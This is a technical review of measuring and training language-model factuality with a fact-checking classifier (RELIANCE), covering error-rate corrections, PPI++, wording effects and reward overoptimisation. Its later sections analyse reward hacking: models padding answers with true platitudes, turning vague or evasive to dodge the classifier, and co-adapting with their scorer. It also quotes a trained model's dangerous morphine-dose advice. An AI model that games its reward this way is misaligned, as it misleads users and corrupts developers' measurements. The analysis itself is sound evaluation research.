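Impossible values also occur in other work when the error rates are estimated from little data. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected a judge's estimates of how often language models recommend titles that aren't in a catalogue. For one film catalogue, only three of the human labels were for titles outside it, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The paper kept the uncorrected rates as its main result.

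### Why the test accuracy is misleading

The classifier reached 97.2% accuracy on a test of mostly false text, but most of what a good model writes is probably true. If 900 of 1,000 steps are true and the test rates hold, the classifier will be right about 89.5% of the time, slightly less often than a program that always answers "True". It will reject about 98 false steps and 103 true ones, so a developer who reads the rejected steps to see what the model gets wrong will find that about half of them are true.

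Balanced accuracy stays at 93.5% in both settings because it doesn't depend on the mix. It also determines the correction's denominator, *s* − *f*, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. This denominator is a standard measure of test quality called *Youden's J*, and it is 0.87 for this classifier. For a program that always gives the same answer, J is zero, so the correction is undefined. That is appropriate because the program's verdicts contain no information about the model.

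The lower J is, the more any error in the other quantities changes the corrected score. With a J of 0.87, an error of one point in *m* changes the corrected score by 1.15 points. A balanced accuracy of 75%, which is typical of evidence-grounded classifiers, gives a J of 0.5, and the same error then changes the corrected score by two points.

Lee and colleagues show that the raw score is too high when the true share is below f / (f + 1 − s) and too low when it is above that. For the RELIANCE classifier the crossover is at about 12%, so the raw score understates the factual accuracy of nearly any model. If false text were the positive class, the crossover would be at 88%, and the raw score would overstate the accuracy of most models.

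### What counts as a step

The correction can't explain why the half-billion-parameter model with mathematical training scored 73.66% and QwQ-32B scored 66.01%. It uses the same two error rates for every model, so *p* always rises with *m* and the ranking stays the same. The gap between these two models grows from 7.7 points to 8.8.

The ranking can change only if the classifier's error rates differ between models, but the difference needn't be large. Suppose 85% of each model's steps were true and the classifier accepted 1.5% of the false ones. It would then produce the published scores if it accepted 86% of the small model's true steps and 77% of QwQ-32B's. The classifier could easily accept a smaller share of QwQ-32B's true steps if they are harder to understand out of context or concern facts that a 3-billion-parameter classifier doesn't know.

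The gap could also come from how a program divides the chain into steps. A step is false if anything in it is false, so longer steps are false more often. Suppose 90% of a model's claims are true, independently of each other. Then 90% of its steps will be true if each contains one claim, but only 73% if each contains three. RELIANCE splits the chain at blank lines and at a few words such as "First," and "Wait,", so a model that writes dense paragraphs will score lower than one that writes the same claims on separate lines.

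Some steps also state few or no facts. In one of the paper's examples, a 1.5-billion-parameter model without RELIANCE training calculates a morphine dose for a one-year-old using a body weight of 2.2 kilograms, when 8 to 12 kilograms is typical. After "Wait," it considers how the child might react and whether to raise the dose, and the program treats this as a separate step. The advice is dangerous, but it contains almost nothing that a fact-checker could call true or false.

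If a share *e* of the steps states no facts and the classifier accepts a share *a* of those, the score becomes

$$m = (1-e)\left[ps + (1-p)f\right] + ea$$

If 80% of a model's factual statements are true and 30% of its steps are empty, its score is 78% when the classifier accepts 95% of the empty steps and 62% when it accepts 40%. Both published scores fall within that range. The value of *a* can't be estimated from the test set, which consisted of whole chains, each containing facts. The reward skips very short steps, which would remove some of the empty ones, but the formula for the evaluation score counts every step.

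For these reasons, the ranking is weak evidence that the small model states facts more reliably than QwQ-32B. A fairer comparison would use a language model to discard steps that only plan or comment, then split the rest into single claims. This would add another source of error, but the classifier would then score single claims for each model.

### Wording that changes the score

Even with comparable steps, the classifier may react to differences in style. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested six automatic checkers that score a summary against its source. They were MiniCheck, a prompt for GPT-4o-mini, SummaC-Conv (which tests whether the source entails the summary), QuestEval (which generates and answers questions about the texts), and two specially trained models, UniEval and AlignScore.

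One study trained a small network to predict human verdicts on summaries using only surface features, such as how many words a summary shares with its source. It labeled summaries "easy" if the network was confident and correct, and "hard" if it was confident and wrong. Every fact-checking classifier did worse on the hard summaries, including the classifiers that held up well on the cases in between. A test set with many easy cases will therefore understate classifiers' error rates on text with misleading surface features.

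The next experiment compared two kinds of edit to summaries with known errors. In one, people had corrected the error with as few changes as possible. In the other, GPT-4 had paraphrased, simplified or reworded the summary in ways intended to preserve its facts. A good checker's score should rise after a correction and stay the same after a rewording. The GPT-4o-mini prompt came closest. Some other checkers' scores changed more after rewording than after correction, though GPT-4 may have introduced a few errors. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave a sentence a lower score when it used "not" to express the same fact.

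Ramprasad and Wallace also tested phrases with no factual content. They chose the fragment "the document discusses" after looking for word pairs common in high-scoring summaries, and wrote a sentence asserting that the summary's information was in the document. With SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, which score from 0 to 1, these phrases on their own scored over 0.2 points higher on average than the real summaries. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its errors did. In one hand-picked case, MiniCheck's score for a claim about the "structural memory" of water rose from 0.005 to 0.49, just short of the usual threshold for acceptance.

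These phrases often raised scores by more than the difference between the scores of summaries by large models, such as GPT-4, and those by much smaller ones. Two models could therefore score differently on such a checker because one uses these phrases more often. This affects the correction because a phrase that raises the scores of false text raises *f* for any model that uses it often.

The added phrases barely changed the GPT-4o-mini prompt's scores, but those scores depended partly on the model's own knowledge. When the source was accurate, the model scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases. This rose to 3.1% when the researchers altered the source to contradict well-known facts, so that the unsupported summary was the true one. That is still rare, and relying on such knowledge might even help a checker meant to judge truth rather than support.

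These results show that strong benchmark performance doesn't guarantee stable error rates across different ways of writing. All six checkers compare a summary with a source, so the results don't show how a closed-book classifier would respond to the same phrases.

### Correcting with a small human-labelled sample

A researcher can have people label some of the steps the model wrote, rather than borrow error rates from an artificial test. The simplest use of those labels is to estimate *s* and *f* and apply the same correction. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for a GPT-5.4 judge that decided whether items from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the judge correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. To get confidence intervals, the researchers resampled the papers and redrew both error rates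 10,000 times, applying the correction each time. The result depends on the judge having the same error rates on all 65,704 pairs as on the labelled ones, as the paper acknowledges.

The best mix of labels depends on which error rate matters more. When most steps are true, nearly all the uncertainty comes from *s*, so most labels should go to true steps. Under a rule that Lee and colleagues derive, the best mix for correcting o1's score with the RELIANCE classifier is about 13 true examples to each false one, but the RELIANCE test set has almost seven false examples to each true one. With 1,000 labels in the recommended ratio, the margin of error for o1 would be about two points instead of six.

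*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, uses the labels differently. People label a random sample of the model's steps, which gives a direct but imprecise estimate of the true share. The classifier then shows whether the sample was typical. In the version known as PPI++, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(m_{\text{all}} - m_{\text{sample}})$$

where ȳ is the share of sampled steps that people judged true, and the two *m* terms are the shares that the classifier accepted among all steps and in the sample. Suppose that people judge 90 of 100 sampled steps true, and the classifier accepts 80% of the sample but 83% of all steps. The sample was probably a little worse than average, so the estimate should go up. With λ = 1 it becomes 93%, and with λ = 0.4 it becomes 91.2%. PPI++ chooses λ to minimise the variance. If the classifier is useless, λ falls to about zero and the estimate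 relies on the human labels alone.

The formulas make it possible to compare the cost. If 93% of a model's steps are true, the classifier has RELIANCE's test error rates and it can score any number of steps, a margin of error of three points needs roughly this many randomly chosen, human-labelled steps:

| Method | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 280 |
| PPI++ | 180 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 540 |

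The correction needs almost twice as many labels as not using the classifier. By the same calculation, it beats human labels alone only when between about 2% and 86% of the steps are true, so it is a poor choice for the best models. Lee and colleagues found a similar result with real judges. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

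The advantage of the Rogan–Gladen correction is that its labels may be reusable. If the classifier's error rates are the same for every model, 540 labels could correct the scores of ten models, while PPI++ would need new labels for each. Lee and colleagues also note that their correction remains unbiased when the share of true text differs between the labelled data and the data being scored, as long as the error rates are the same in both.

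How safe is that assumption? Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested it by comparing two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers. These are the differences in accuracy, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge. A positive number means that Gemma did better:

| Estimate | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
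| Raw judge scores | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen with shared error rates | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| PPI++ with labels for each model | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the raw scores ranked the wrong model first, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. The corrected 95% interval ran from −49 to −19, so a researcher would have confidently reported the wrong winner. Dividing by J magnifies any difference in the judge's behaviour on the two models' answers. Here that difference was large, with J at 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09, barely better than guessing, for Gemma's. PPI++ identified the right winner but overestimated its lead, and its interval, from +6 to +24, missed the true value.

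Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, with confidence intervals for both. This would have given clear warning in biology but not in mathematics, where the interval for the difference in J included zero even though the shared correction still showed a clear lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied. The RELIANCE classifier's J on its own test is much higher than any of these J values, but nobody has published its J on the steps of o1, QwQ-32B or any other model it scored.

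High agreement with people isn't enough to justify using a judge's raw scores either. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated experiments that compare conditions using a judge's scores. For many common measures of agreement on numerical ratings, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist was greatest when agreement was "almost perfect". A likely reason is that a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a small bias towards one condition looks statistically significant. In one demonstration, a real judge with "substantial agreement" produced a highly significant false finding.

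Arawjo's software, evalstats, applies PPI to the usual statistical tests. One example uses human labels for 25 of 80 items for each of three models, and the software reports no statistics if there are fewer than 15 human labels. As a rule of thumb, a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and human labels is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. For the RELIANCE classifier on a model with 93% true steps, the test error rates imply a squared correlation of about 0.34. The classifier would save some labelling, but people would still have to do most of it.

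Comparing a single model before and after training also requires separate labels for each version. If training changes how the model writes, it can change the classifier's error rates as well as the share of true steps, so the raw gain in score reflects both changes. The distilled half-billion-parameter model gained 49.9 points. A few hundred human labels on steps from each version would show how much of that gain was factual improvement.

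## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy the classifier

A test only measures how a classifier handles the kinds of text it contains. Reinforcement learning makes a model write more of whatever the classifier accepts, including kinds of text that were rare in the test or missing from it. A classifier that made very few errors on the test can therefore become a poor reward within a single training run.

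Suppose one in every 200 false steps is a vague claim without names or dates, and the classifier accepts all of these and rejects every other false step. On a representative test, its error pass rate is 0.5%. During training, each update raises the odds that a false step is vague by, say, 10%. After 56 updates, vague claims make up half of the model's false steps, and after 104 they make up 99%. The error pass rate is now 99%, although the classifier hasn't changed and would still score 0.5% on the original test.

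*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern across many kinds of reward. Early in training, responses that earn a high reward are usually good. Stronger optimisation pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the scorer's training data, where superficial features mostly determine the score.

### Overoptimisation curves

The classic measurements of this effect concern reward models that predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, could not afford enough human judgements, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller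 reward models (the proxy) and tracked the score the large reward model gave its responses (the gold reward).

The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. To describe the curve, the team measured how far training had moved the language model from its starting point. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every response the same probability and grows as they move apart. If *d* is its square root, the gold reward under reinforcement learning follows

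$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant α describes the initial improvement, and β describes how strongly optimizing against the proxy reduces the gold reward later on. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, the gold reward peaks at 1.36 when *d* is 2.7 and falls back to its pre-training level when *d* reaches 7.4.

Choosing the best of *n* responses by proxy reward follows a similar formula, with *d* in place of log *d*. Gao and colleagues worked out this formula from experiments with *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for *n* up to 60,000.

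Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers are always better in that data, for example, the proxy will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. Noise makes the gold reward smaller than the proxy predicts, but under standard assumptions the gold reward still rises whenever the proxy reward does.

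Larger proxies and more training data made the problem less severe. Weak evidence also suggested that proxies with the same loss on held-out data are equally robust, whatever their size, so a test score is of some use as a guide to robustness. But those held-out pairs came from the language model that the team was about to optimise, whereas the RELIANCE classifier's test consists of chains by DeepSeek-R1, with and without swapped names.

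*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for response length did not prevent the decline in these methods and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much movement a given amount of data can support. In a simplified setting, they prove that the gain in true quality is at most

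$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

*K* is the KL divergence the developer allows, *M* is the number of labelled comparisons, *p* is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given question, and σ is the spread of true quality. Once *K* exceeds the logarithm, increasing it further can't raise this limit. If *p* is 1, 10,000 comparisons support a divergence of about 9.9 and 100,000 support about 12.2, so ten times the data raises the limit by only 11%. A curve of this shape closely fitted the experimental results, though the experiments used best-of-*n* selection and a related reweighting method instead of reinforcement learning.

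All three studies are about preferences between responses, so their numbers don't apply to true-or-false verdicts. The mechanism should still apply, since a fact-checking classifier also learns from a limited sample of text.

### What the RELIANCE gains rest on

For RELIANCE, there is only a proxy score, because the classifier that supplied the reward also scored the result. The first version of the paper reports no human check of the steps that the classifier accepted. The test had 100 questions, enough to show that a rise of nearly 50 points wasn't chance, but adding more questions would not show whether the accepted steps were true.

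Jiao and colleagues also trained the distilled half-billion-parameter model with some of the rewards removed:

| Rewards used in training | Steps accepted |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 42.20% |
| All four | 92.10% |
| All except the factual reward | 43.53% |
| All except the similarity reward | 82.87% |
| All except the format reward | Training failed |
| All except the length reward | Training failed |
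| Factual reward only | Training failed |

They conclude from the third row that the factual reward is the cornerstone of the improvement. Training on the classifier's verdicts did raise the classifier's acceptance rate, and training on everything else barely raised it. But a model could produce this result either by becoming more accurate or by learning what the classifier accepts.

The similarity reward provides slightly better evidence of real improvement. It compares the final answer with a reference and doesn't involve the classifier, yet including it raised the share of accepted steps by nine points. This suggests that the classifier's score is somewhat related to getting the answer right, though the evidence is only one comparison on one small model.

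The failure with the factual reward alone is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't describe what went wrong. It may have been a formatting problem rather than reward hacking. Without the format reward, a model may stop marking where its reasoning ends, and the program then can't find the steps to score.

During training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's output was "chaotic and humanly unreadable" for roughly the first 150 of 200 updates, and its rewards fluctuated widely. It then settled into a stable way of writing, at about 700 tokens per response. The paper reports that responses became 5.5% shorter overall, so the model didn't raise its score simply by writing much less.

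### Caution or avoidance

The published sample answers suggest what that model did instead. One question was why the fourth Captain America film has a different actor from the earlier ones. Chris Evans played the lead in the first three, and Anthony Mackie in the fourth. Before training, the model wrote that Patrick Stewart starred in the first film and a "Michael F. Wilson" in the second. It also invented two directors and placed the character in "Marvel's DC universe". After training, it named no actors or directors, and it wrote eight times in four paragraphs of reasoning that it was not sure or not certain. Its final answer referred the user to official information.

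The paper's other example is the morphine question, from a parent who wants to treat a vomiting one-year-old. Unlike the untrained model, the trained one gave no dose and repeatedly advised seeing a doctor.

Jiao and colleagues consider these changes appropriately cautious. If a model can't identify who played Captain America, its answer should say so, and leaving out the material about Patrick Stewart harms no one. The new morphine answer is also clearly safer than the old one.

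The other reading is that the model learned to avoid anything the classifier could flag. The classifier's false examples all came from swapping names, dates and similar items, so it has little basis for flagging a sentence that contains none of these. The trained model's answers do contain errors without such items. It wrote that the main characters were all different in the first few films, although Steve Rogers is the hero of all three. It also expressed doubt about whether the actor had changed, although the question had already stated this. In the morphine case, it suggested that the drug is often used in such cases, added "but I'm not certain", and never told the parent not to give it.

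The factual reward may favour vagueness even when the model knows the answer. At the classifier's test rates, a step that names an actor and is right with probability *p* earns an average of 0.885p + 0.015(1 − p). If the classifier accepts a share *a* of vague steps, a vague step earns *a*, which is the better choice whenever

$$p < \frac{a - 0.015}{0.87}$$

If the classifier accepts half of all vague steps, naming someone gets a higher expected reward only when the model's confidence in the name is at least 56%. If it accepts 80%, the model's confidence needs to be 90%. Above 88.5%, a vague step gets a higher expected reward even when the model is certain. The similarity reward favors naming someone, but only in the final answer. Nobody has published the value of *a*.

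Wang and colleagues point out that a simple reward often gives the same score to very different behaviour. A fact-checking classifier can pass both honest doubt and evasion, so its score can't distinguish them. A cautious model should drop the claims it would have got wrong and keep most of the others, while an evasive one should drop both. To tell which has happened, a researcher could count true claims in the reasoning before and after training, or check whether the trained model still answers the questions it used to get right. Requiring a best guess would then show whether the model had lost any missing answers or was only withholding them.

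### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

A team at Meta encountered the same problem with long answers. They report in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that models wrote much shorter and less detailed answers when the reward measured only factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that evidence supports. This happens because an answer made up of one supported claim has the same precision as an answer made up of fifty, and is far easier to write.

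To compute precision, they used VeriScore, a program in which language models extract the claims from an answer and check each one against web search results. They reduced the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds, which made it practical during training. If VeriScore finds *T* claims and supports *F* of them, the team's full reward is

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{answer beats reference}]$$

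The first term measures precision and the second measures detail. The third term, meant to keep answers relevant, adds μ if a language model judges the answer better than one from a reference model. A response in the wrong format gets −1 instead.

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B with different versions of this reward, after first fine-tuning it on its own most precise answers. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to the original model's:

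| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

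The precision-only model in this table gave more supported claims than the original, contrary to the warning about less detailed answers. The 1 in the denominator may explain this. It gives an answer with a single correct claim a score of 0.5 and an answer with ten correct claims 0.91, so the model no longer benefits from giving very short answers. Training on precision alone did hurt the win rate, however.

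Rewarding precision and detail together produced the highest precision but the worst answers, because the model learned to add true general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney, saying that details of his work were not readily available, and then listing many correct facts about immigration law. The redundant steps in FaithRL were a similar response to this kind of reward.

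The relevance term largely solved this problem. Meta's main model uses only precision and relevance, with λ set to zero, and still gives 23% more supported claims than the original. A model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses fixed pairs of better and worse answers, reached almost the same precision (67.8%) but a win rate of only 37.8%, so comparing precision alone would have made the two models look equally good.

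The evaluation was partly independent of the reward because it used different underlying models for VeriScore and a different judge for the win rate. But the reward applied only to the final answers, so these results don't show whether the reasoning before them became more accurate.

### All-or-nothing rewards

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) remove partial credit in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. Their *binary retrieval-augmented reward* is 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between the response and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise.

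Under this rule, a model can't make up for a false claim by adding true ones. Adding 15 true platitudes to an answer with four true claims and one false one raises its precision from 80% to 95%, but the binary reward is zero in both cases.

The team trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and, for comparison, with VeriScore's precision. AlpacaEval, in the last column, has a language model judge answers to open-ended requests:

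| Reward | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| VeriScore precision | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The binary reward reduced errors more than the VeriScore reward did and barely harmed answer quality. But the VeriScore reward appears to lack the relevance term that Meta's team added, so the table doesn't show that a binary reward is better than Meta's full version.

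Chen and colleagues also ran the kind of tests that could distinguish caution from avoidance in RELIANCE. In short biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so almost all of the reduction was in wrong or unsupported claims.

On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, the trained model declined to answer 55.2% of the time. Based on the published rates, its share of correct answers fell from about 20.4% to 18.0%, while its share of wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. If it had declined the same number of questions at random, it would have answered only about 10% of all questions correctly. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training. The model had therefore kept its knowledge and become fairly good at declining questions it would have answered wrongly.

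The binary reward does not require this good behaviour. A refusal gets the same reward as a correct answer, so a model could get the maximum reward by refusing everything. The reward also favours short responses. If each claim is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a response with ten claims is free of errors 60% of the time, but a response with 40 claims is free of errors only 13% of the time. Training did produce overly short answers when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was too weak.

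The verifier checks only for contradictions, so it also passes false claims that no document mentions. The model could have learned to exploit this as well, but unsupported claims, which the team's evaluation counted as errors, also decreased.

Whether the same approach would work for reasoning chains depends on how often the verifier rejects true text. If it judged each step separately, one wrongly rejected step would reduce the reward for a true chain to zero, and long chains would often contain one. Judging the whole chain at once would avoid this problem and suit the RELIANCE classifier, which was trained on whole chains. However, the reward would no longer show which step was wrong.

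### Limiting drift and updating the classifier

Chen and colleagues relied on the KL penalty that GRPO already includes. In one comparison, a weight of 0.001 let the model exploit the reward with short answers, while 0.003 prevented this. The main experiments used 0.001 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.003 for the 4-billion-parameter model, so developers may have to tune the weight for each model.

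Gao and colleagues are less optimistic about such penalties. In their experiments, the gold reward depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, regardless of the penalty's strength, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Jiao and colleagues cite GRPO's penalty as a protection against reward hacking, but they don't report how far their models moved from the starting model or compare different penalty strengths. To set the penalty so that it stops a model before it goes too far, a developer has to know where that point is. The classifier's rising score doesn't show this, so the developer needs a second measure of quality.

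Another remedy is to retrain the scorer during training on what the model now writes. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula. If *k* successive reward models each cover an equal part of the distance *d*, the final gold reward increases by

$$\beta d \log k$$

With the earlier values of 1 and 0.5, the gold reward at *d* = 7.4 is zero with a single reward model and would be 5.1 with four successive ones. This is a calculation, not an experiment. It assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up, and it must fail for very large *k*.

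The gain depends on accurate labels for the new text. Repeating the RELIANCE procedure on the trained model's output would be a mistake, because the procedure labels all unedited text as true. If the model had learned to write vague falsehoods, the updated classifier would accept them even more readily. Wang and colleagues warn of this kind of outcome, in which a model and its scorer adapt to each other and develop the same blind spots. To avoid it, people or an evidence-grounded checker would have to label a sample of the new steps.

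### A separate scorer for evaluation

The simplest protection is to evaluate the trained model with something other than the reward. Chen and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to compute the reward and GPT-4.1 models to evaluate the long answers. Nie and colleagues also used a different model to judge FaithRL's sentences. If RELIANCE's gains are real, a checker that relies on evidence should find a similar improvement in the same steps.

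Evaluating with a different model is not enough, though, if it measures the same thing as the reward. In Meta's experiments, training with the reward for precision and detail also produced the best factual scores on the separate version of VeriScore used in the evaluation. Only comparing whole answers showed that they had become less useful. For reasoning chains, the second measure should therefore include the number of correct and relevant claims as well as the share of claims that are correct.

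A separate measure also becomes less independent if developers use it to choose the final model. Chen and colleagues stopped training if a model's score fell by more than 10% on any of their tests of general ability, then reported results on those same tests, so the small losses in their table are less surprising. They don't seem to have applied this rule to the model trained on VeriScore's precision, which lost far more than 10% on AlpacaEval. Some of the gap between the two rewards may therefore come from when training stopped.
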